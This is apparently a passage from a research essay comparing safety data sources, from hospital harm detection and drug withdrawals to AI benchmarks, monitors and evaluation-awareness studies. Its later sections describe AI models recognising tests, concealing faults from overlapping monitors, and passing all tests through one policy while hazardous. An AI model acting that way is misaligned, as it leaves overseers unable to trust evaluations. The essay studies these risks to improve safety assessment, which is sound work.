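Record review is clearly the best of the three for estimating how often patients come to harm, but it isn't necessarily the most useful for every decision. About 93% of the events it found were in the two mildest categories, and it found no more deaths than the indicators did. Eight deaths are too few to rank the sources, but a hospital that cared mainly about deaths could not assume that record review was ten times as good as the indicators because it found ten times as many events. Classen and colleagues did not judge which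 events were preventable, so the totals don't show how many a hospital could have avoided.

Finding an event helps future patients only if somebody acts on it. *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, a 2025 report by the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG), examined how hospitals' own systems handled events that harmed Medicare patients. The hospitals had missed half of the events, investigated few of the rest, and made improvements after even fewer. Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* reports that the hospitals had captured 94 events and had investigated 17 of the 48 with enough information to check. Better detection alone would have changed little for the other 31, which the hospitals had already found.

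### What led regulators to withdraw drugs

Voluntary reports look much more valuable in a study that started from decisions to withdraw drugs. *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2016) covers drugs that regulators or manufacturers withdrew for safety reasons, almost all between 1953 and 2013, and records the strongest kind of evidence available before each drug's first withdrawal.

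| Strongest evidence available | Withdrawn drugs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Systematic reviews | 6 | 1% |
| Randomised studies | 27 | 6% |
| Non-randomised studies | 43 | 9% |
| Case reports | 330 | 71% |
| Reasoning from mechanisms, including animal studies | 56 | 12% |

Case reports describe individual patients who became ill after taking a drug. They were the strongest evidence available in 330 drug withdrawals, so without them the decision-makers would have had to rely on reasoning about how the drug works. This suggests that case reports have a high marginal value, although the case-report category could also include case-control studies, which compare affected patients with others.

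The hospital study counted the events each source found, while the withdrawal study counted the decisions each source supported. A source can do badly on the first measure and well on the second. Suppose a drug causes liver failure in 500 people and doctors report 1% of the cases. The regulator should expect five reports and has a 99.3% chance of receiving at least one. Five is far below the true count, but if such patients almost never suffer liver failure otherwise, it may be enough to justify withdrawal. Five reports of infections caught in hospital would be much less informative, because every large hospital has some infections and a manager needs to know the rate.

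The withdrawal study has its own selection problem because it includes only drugs that came off the market. It can't show how often similar reports raised a false alarm about a drug that stayed on sale. Withdrawing a drug also isn't necessarily a better decision than keeping it on sale. Each of 179 drugs was withdrawn in only one country, perhaps because regulators elsewhere found the evidence unconvincing or had never approved the drug.

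Reliance on case reports has fallen over time. They were the strongest evidence for 85% of the withdrawn drugs launched in the 1950s, 64% of those from the 1990s, and 35% of those from 2000 to 2008, though that last group contains only 26 drugs. Reports did not always lead to quick action. The median time from the first report to the first withdrawal was six years, or three for drugs launched after 1960. When harms were reported sooner after launch, the time from report to withdrawal was no shorter.

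### Estimating what every source missed

Adding up the events from several sources gives only a minimum, since some events may appear in none of them. Capture-recapture uses the overlap between sources to estimate how many events are missing from all of them. Ecologists developed it to count wild animals. They mark the animals they catch, release them, and see what share of the next catch is marked. *Measuring underreporting and under-ascertainment in infectious disease datasets* explains that in medicine the mark is usually a patient's identification number.

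Suppose source A finds 40 events, source B finds 50, and 20 appear in both. A found 20 of B's 50 events, or 40%. If A also found 40% of all events, there must be 40/0.4 = 100 in total. The general formula is

estimated total = (events in A × events in B) / events in both

The two sources found 40 + 50 − 20 = 70 different events, so about 30 are missing from both.

This works only if the sources are independent, meaning that an event in one is neither more nor less likely to be in the other. In the table, the true total is always 100 and only the overlap changes.

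| Events in both | Found by at least one source | Estimated total | Estimated number missed | True number missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 80 | 200 | 120 | 20 |
| 20 | 70 | 100 | 30 | 30 |
| 30 | 60 | 67 | 7 | 40 |

In the last row, the sources are positively correlated, perhaps because both tend to find obvious events. The large overlap makes each source look thorough, so the assessor concludes that almost no events are missing when 40 are missing. Events that no source could record also cause underestimates. If another 100 events had left no trace, all three estimates would stay the same.

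A third source, C, helps to reveal the correlation between A and B. An analyst can check whether the events in C that also appear in A are more likely than the other events in C to appear in B. *Measuring underreporting* cites advice to use at least three sources for this reason, but adding sources cannot reveal events that none of them could record.

The hospital study can't be used to estimate how many events were missed, because it didn't publish which sources found each event. Its three counts add up to exactly 393, so the published totals credit no event to more than one source. *Coverage of the national surveillance system for human Salmonella infections, Belgium, 2016-2020* gives a commonly used variant, Chapman's formula, which adds one to each count and subtracts one from the result, so it gives an answer even when the overlap is zero. For record review and the indicators, that answer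 would be 355 × 36 − 1 = 12,779 events, an absurd 16 for each patient in stays that averaged less than five days. Either the sources tended to find different events, or the researchers credited each event to just one source.

*Use of the Capture-Recapture Method to Estimate the Frequency* applied the method to kidney injuries caused by drugs in France. A group of patients specifically assessed for such injuries provided 75% of the cases, and the national database of voluntary reports provided 6.1%. If the two sources were independent, together they would find 1 − 0.25 × 0.939 = 76.5% of the cases, so the reports would add only 1.5 percentage points. As the drug withdrawals show, those few extra cases could still include one that changes a decision.

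### When a more accurate test is worth less

None of these counts includes the effect of delay, which can reverse a ranking. *A value of information framework for assessing the trade-offs associated with uncertainty* (Hagiwara, Paoli and colleagues, 2022) compared two hypothetical tests of a chemical to which 350 million people are exposed. Test A costs $5,000, takes a year, and narrows the plausible range of the chemical's toxicity to 10,000-fold. Test B costs $5 million, takes five years, and narrows the range to 100-fold.

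They considered two kinds of regulator. One balances the cost of controls against the benefit to health. The other imposes controls only if it is at least 95% sure that the risk exceeds a fixed target. The table shows each test's value in billions of dollars when the harm is fatal, before and after accounting for delay.

| Regulator | Initial uncertainty | A, immediate | B, immediate | A, delayed | B, delayed |
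|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed target | Toxicity, 10-million-fold | 31.4 | 36.7 | 28.9 | 23.1 |
| Fixed target | Toxicity, 100,000-fold | 0.18 | 2.26 | 0.17 | 1.42 |
| Fixed target | Toxicity and exposure | 0.02 | 9.89 | 0.02 | 6.23 |
| Balances costs | Toxicity, 10-million-fold | 9.82 | 11.27 | 6.96 | −2.26 |
| Balances costs | Toxicity, 100,000-fold | 0.74 | 1.38 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| Balances costs | Toxicity and exposure | 3.99 | 7.53 | 1.60 | −4.62 |

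Test B would be better in every row if results were immediate, but with the delay, each test is better in three rows. Subtracting the price of the tests doesn't change any of these rankings.

In the second row, A is nearly worthless because it rarely makes the regulator sure enough to act. It leads to controls in 0.1% of cases, compared with 9.6% for B. In the fourth row, B is worse than no test. Without the test, a regulator who balances costs would have cut exposure by 73% immediately, but in this model it waits for the results, and people remain exposed for five more years. Temporary controls during testing could avoid much of that loss. The regulator with a fixed target could not have acted without a test, so it is better off with a late result than with none.

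Ranking by value per dollar changes the order again, putting A first in all six rows because it costs a thousandth as much. This matters when a limited budget has to cover many of the more than 86,000 chemicals on the US inventory. An assessor with a large budget for a single chemical should compare the net values instead.

Hagiwara and colleagues chose their inputs for illustration. *EPA Value of Information Report* (Devito, Harrill and colleagues, 2024) applied the approach to a real choice between traditional toxicity testing and a five-day animal study that measures gene activity. The results favoured the five-day study. The US Environmental Protection Agency developed both the five-day method and the analysis, so an independent repeat would be useful.

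Drug regulators have also measured the marginal value of a slow test, the two-year rat cancer study. Companies used the other evidence about a drug to predict the study's result. *ICH S1 prospective evaluation study* describes how regulators assessed each result, unblinded the prediction, and judged whether the study had added anything to the assessment of human cancer risk. *Reducing animal use in carcinogenicity testing* reports that the exercise covered 45 compounds over 12 years. Companies may now argue that a particular drug doesn't need the rat study. The study can take up to four years from planning to final report, according to *ICH S1 prospective evaluation study and weight of evidence assessments*. The exercise tested how well the other evidence predicts tumours in rats, not whether that evidence or the rat study correctly predicts cancer in people.

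### Which features carry over to AI systems

The hospital study design should work well for AI systems. A developer could take a random sample of sessions, check them all using user reports, automated monitors and detailed human review, and publish which sources found each fault. Knowing how much the sources overlap would be especially useful because AI incidents are under-reported. The developer could also plant known faults to test the human reviewers, which a hospital can't do with injuries.

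Capture-recapture transfers less easily because it requires both sources to cover the same events. Suppose an AI product causes 100 incidents a month. User reports cover January and February and catch 40% of incidents, while a monitor covers February and March and catches 50%. The reports contain 80 incidents, the monitor finds 100, and 20 appear in both, so the formula gives a total of 80 × 100 / 20 = 400, when only 300 occurred over the three months. In February alone, the reports contain 40 incidents, the monitor finds 50, and 20 appear in both, so the formula gives the correct total of 100. An assessor therefore needs a period when both sources covered the same users and the same version of the system. That period may be short for AI products.

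A drug's chemical structure stays the same for decades, so a case report is still relevant several years later. But OpenAI published its system cards for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 about a month apart. At that pace, many generations of models would pass in the three years regulators typically took to act on a report. A slow, accurate test therefore loses value faster for AI than in the toxicity example, unless its result also applies to later models.

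AI incidents also differ from adverse drug events. Many may come from a single fault, as with the tests run by Irregular, so an assessor should count distinct faults as well as incidents. Unlike a drug, an AI model may also recognise that it is being tested and write part of its own safety record. If it conceals a fault from two monitors at once, an estimate of missed events based on how much the monitors' findings overlap will be too low.

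The rat-study exercise may be the easiest to copy. Assessors who already record their estimates before and after reading a source would only need to compare both estimates with what happens once the system is in use. Because new models appear so often, several assessors could collect 45 cases in far less than 12 years, though the earliest cases might be of little use for judging the newest models.

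## How far AI safety data sources repeat one another

Hospital researchers can measure overlap by checking which sources recorded the same patient's injury. AI researchers often have only one score per model from each source, so they measure how similarly two sources rank the models. The usual measure is Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the orders are identical, around 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

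### Ordinary chats and high-stakes audits

Sheahan and Carroll compared two sources that look quite different. One was the assessment mentioned earlier, in which their OpenAI judge reviewed WildChat replies from 15 models and counted anything it labelled misaligned. The other was Anthropic's Petri, the program whose transcripts AuditBench's agent read. Petri tests for high-stakes misbehaviour in scenarios such as an imminent shutdown, and a separate model judges the transcripts. The Petri scores came from *Alignment is not solved* (Leike, 2026).

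For the eleven models with both scores, the rank correlation was 0.973, and both sources gave the same order for 53 of the 55 pairs of models. This is surprising because most of the WildChat conversations were short and everyday, and 3% consisted of only a greeting.

Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations for the agreement between the scores and don't choose between them. Ordinary chats may reveal a broad safety trait that also governs how a model behaves when the stakes are high. If so, an outsider could use inexpensive public data as a partial substitute for an elaborate audit. Alternatively, Petri's overall score may depend largely on ordinary faults, such as invented facts or excessive compliance. In that case, an assessor with both scores would still have little evidence about sabotage or deception.

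Release date may also contribute to the agreement between the rankings. Leike reports that Anthropic's models became much better aligned during 2025, and that OpenAI's and Google's improved around the same time. If newer models do better on both tests, the rankings will agree even if the improvements had separate causes. Comparing models released around the same time would help test this.

Two data sources can also rank models similarly overall but differently on particular faults. When Sheahan and Carroll ranked OpenAI's models on each of 18 faults, the rankings from WildChat had an average correlation of only 0.57 with those from real use. Each correlation is imprecise because it covers at most five models.

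### Common factors behind benchmark scores

Ren, Basart and colleagues gave an early warning about overlap in *Safetywashing* (2024). They combined 12 ability benchmarks into one capability score, a weighted sum chosen to capture as much of the variation among models as possible. It accounted for 71% of the variation among 26 chat models. They then correlated this score with results on safety benchmarks, where higher always meant safer.

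| Benchmark | Intended to measure | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoidance of common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment of demographic groups | 0.33 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoidance of stereotypes | 0.29 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoidance of harmful choices in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Resistance to repeating the user's opinion | −0.67 |

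The ability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another, so ETHICS and TruthfulQA were at least as strongly correlated with capability as a typical ability test. An assessor who already knows how capable a model is would learn little more about its rank from them. Ren and colleagues call presenting such capability gains as safety progress "safetywashing". A strong negative correlation is also overlap, because one ranking can still be partly predicted from the other. A benchmark with a low correlation with capability measures something else, but it may not measure safety well.

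Later studies have confirmed that ability tests overlap heavily. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) attributes 75% of the variation in ten benchmarks across 156 models to a single factor. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), one component accounts for 90% of the variation in five benchmarks across 19 models, although a programming test and a test of difficult general knowledge were almost uncorrelated (0.04). The two percentages aren't directly comparable. The 90% comes from principal component analysis, which, as *One Capability or Many?* (2026) explains, includes some of each benchmark's own noise, while factor analysis counts only the variation the benchmarks share.

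Safety benchmarks have less in common. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, analysed eight of them and found that one factor explained 47% of the variation among 134 models. Three factors, which they named refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, explained 77%. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which both test whether a model refuses harmful requests, had a correlation of 0.89. Models that refused more often on either benchmark also tended to refuse more of the harmless but dangerous-looking requests in another test. Truthfulness was almost unrelated to refusal strictness.

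These three groups also correspond to how the benchmarks were scored. Language models scored all four benchmarks in the refusal group, and simple text matching scored both benchmarks in the contextual-harm group. The contextual-harm group includes AdvBench, even though it tests refusal of harmful requests, as HarmBench does. The groups may therefore partly reflect how researchers scored the answers.

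*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) gives stronger evidence of this problem from 53 models and 56 benchmarks. Safety benchmarks meant to measure the same thing often ranked models quite differently. In a subset covering reasoning, comprehension and refusal, two benchmarks were more alike if a language model scored both. Once the researchers accounted for this, measuring the same concept no longer made benchmarks more alike.

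Safety tests of AI agents agree even less. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reports that the rankings from four of them agreed no better than chance. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran three such tests on the same 18 models. Llama 3.1 8B was the best at avoiding harmful tasks but the worst at recognising harmless records of agent activity, correctly identifying only 4% of them.

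An assessor needs to know that a source tracks some real hazard before treating its low overlap with other sources as new information, because random numbers would also show low overlap. On one of these benchmarks, a program that answered "unsafe" to every question would score 0.69 on the headline measure, higher than five of 21 real models.

### Why separate sources make the same mistakes

Overlap is most dangerous when sources share errors, because their agreement then looks like confirmation. A model's awareness that it is being tested can affect many tests at once. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) reports that during a stage of o3's training meant to improve its abilities, the share of alignment tests in which the model wrote that its alignment was being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%. The share stayed at zero on ability tests, although broader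 reasoning about graders and oversight increased on both kinds of test. Several alignment tests could therefore share a bias that ability tests lack.

The bias may differ between tests. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) studied 37 open models. On average, the models complied with fewer harmful requests both when told that a grader would assess the answer and when told that the situation was real. Only one of 15 correlations between different measures of awareness was statistically significant, so an assessor can't measure awareness once and apply the same correction to every test.

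It is also unclear how much awareness of being tested changes the results. In *SayDo* (2026), a test of models that control robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes where its reasoning suggested it suspected a test, and in 39% of the others. But the episodes were not randomly assigned to these groups, and *SayDo* reports no systematic effect of awareness on outcomes. Leike's best guess is that awareness played a minor part in the improvement of Anthropic's models.

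Sources can also repeat one another because they share a grader. If one model grades both a benchmark and a set of real conversations, it may miss the same fault in each, as could have happened in Deployment Simulation. Using several graders helps less than one might expect because their errors overlap. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that a panel of nine language models provided as much information as 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, while fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that ten judges were equivalent to 3.51 independent ones, with a figure of 2.89 on a set of safety comparisons.

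Tests can also share prompts and assumptions about how harm happens. Kaur found that AdvBench and HarmBench cover a narrow and partly redundant range of attacks, and *Surfacing Semantic Orthogonality Across Model Safety Benchmarks* (2025) reports repetition and gaps across several sets of safety prompts. Of the 40 agent benchmarks that *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis* examines, 34 use a sandbox (an isolated test environment) and only one uses a live system. Running all 40 might therefore still miss a fault that appears only on live systems.

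Finally, one developer may choose all the evidence. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that outside audit results most often reach the public through developers' system cards. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) acknowledges that developers have an incentive to disclose selectively, and *Evaluation Cards* (2026) asks developers to address the "file-drawer" risk that some evaluations go unreported.

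Selective publication can make test results seem much stronger evidence of safety than they are. Suppose a hazardous model has a 50% chance of passing each of ten independent tests, and an acceptable model has a 90% chance. The developer runs all ten and, if the model passes at least five, publishes only five passes. A reader who thinks there were only five tests would calculate a likelihood ratio of (0.5/0.9)⁵ = 0.053, which divides the odds that the model is hazardous by 19. But a hazardous model has a 62% chance of passing at least five of ten tests, and an acceptable one is almost certain to. The correct ratio is therefore 0.62, which divides the odds by only 1.6.

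### When one policy determines every test result

Kaur describes an extreme form of overlap, in which a model that detects a test always follows the same policy, such as refusing anything suspicious. Whether the model is hazardous then affects the results only through that policy. Adding tests may show more clearly what the policy is, but all the results together are a garbling of it, in the terms used earlier, so they can't provide more information about the hazard than the policy itself does.

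For example, suppose 90% of hazardous models detect every test and then behave exactly as an acceptable model would. The other 10% don't hide, and each test has a 50% chance of catching one of them. If acceptable models always pass, the likelihood ratio after n clean tests is

0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5ⁿ

If a hazardous model is 0.95 times as likely as a safe one to pass one test, and never less than 0.9 times as likely to pass all the tests because they overlap, then an initial 10% probability of hazard can't fall below 9.1%, however many tests the model passes. An assessor who treated 100 tests as independent would raise 0.95 to the 100th power and conclude that the probability of hazard was 0.07%.

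The argument applies only if the model recognises all the tests and responds to them with a single policy. Nayan and colleagues' results suggest that current open models are less consistent. Kaur also says that the argument doesn't prove how tight the limit is in practice. But it gives a reason to look for evidence that doesn't depend on how the model behaves when it detects a test, such as its training data or records of use in which it didn't suspect a test.

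### Why a dozen models cannot separate two similar sources

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether WildChat or Petri better predicts how often models cause harm after release. The obvious method is a regression that predicts the harm rate from both scores and estimates a separate effect for each. If the scores have a correlation of r, the variance of each estimated effect is larger than it would be with unrelated scores by a factor of

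1/(1 − r²)

With r = 0.973, this variance inflation factor is 18.8. The standard error is its square root, 4.3 times as large.

Suppose the two scores together explain half of the variation in harm among 12 models, with harm and both scores measured in standard deviations. If the scores were uncorrelated, each estimated effect would have a standard error of about 0.24. With a correlation of 0.973, the standard error would be about 1.02, and the 95% confidence interval would extend 2.3 on either side of the estimate. An interval that wide would usually be consistent with either source providing all the useful information. Reducing the standard error to 0.24 again would take about 170 models.

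This calculation is only an illustration, because 0.973 is a correlation between ranks and the formula uses the correlation between scores. The rank correlation is also uncertain because it is based on only 11 models, with a rough 95% interval of 0.89 to 0.99. That range would put the inflation factor between about 5 and 75. The regression might still predict harm well from the two scores together, but it couldn't show which one to drop.

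### What assessors can do about overlap

The simplest remedy is to group similar sources and spend less on each group. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues could estimate their three traits with three fixed tests of 25 questions, less than 2% of the original questions. But grouping sources by overall scores risks combining ones that differ on the fault that matters. WildChat and Petri would be grouped together based on their rankings, even though only WildChat estimates how often faults occur in ordinary chats and only Petri shows how a model reacts to a threatened shutdown.

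Another remedy is to use sources that fail for different reasons. Choosing a grader from another company only partly achieves this, because *Agreement Overstates Evidence* finds that shared errors remain after a change of model family or prompt style. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports correlated errors even between two different kinds of automated judge. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) recommends checking each judge against known answers for each model it grades, because judges tend to overrate models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same provider. Outsiders' records, such as Hugging Face's from the July breach, can share fewer errors with other sources because they don't depend on the developer's monitors or on any model's reasoning.

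Experiments can separate sources that always move together in existing data. To test the two explanations for the WildChat and Petri result, researchers could train some models to show ordinary faults, some to sabotage their users in rare high-stakes situations, some to do both and some to do neither. If Petri's overall score barely changed when they added only the sabotage, the score would mainly be measuring ordinary faults. Because the researchers would set faults and sabotage independently, the correlation between the two would be zero and the variance inflation factor would be 1. Planted faults may not resemble natural ones, so the result would need support from real models.

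Researchers can study evaluation awareness by keeping the task the same and changing only the signs that it is a test, as Nayan and colleagues did. Giving the same transcripts to different graders separates the grader's effect from the prompts' effect.

Assessors should report a range of ranks when the data can't separate two sources. Wang and colleagues' comparison of agent benchmarks shows how unstable a single figure can be. With seven models, two benchmarks had a correlation of −0.64, which looked like a trade-off between two kinds of safety. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02, and leaving out one developer at a time moved it between −0.22 and 0.39. An assessor could recalculate a ranking of sources, leaving out one developer, grader or group of similar tests at a time, and report each source's highest and lowest rank. That range would still be too narrow if all the sources shared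 an error, because leaving one out would not remove it.
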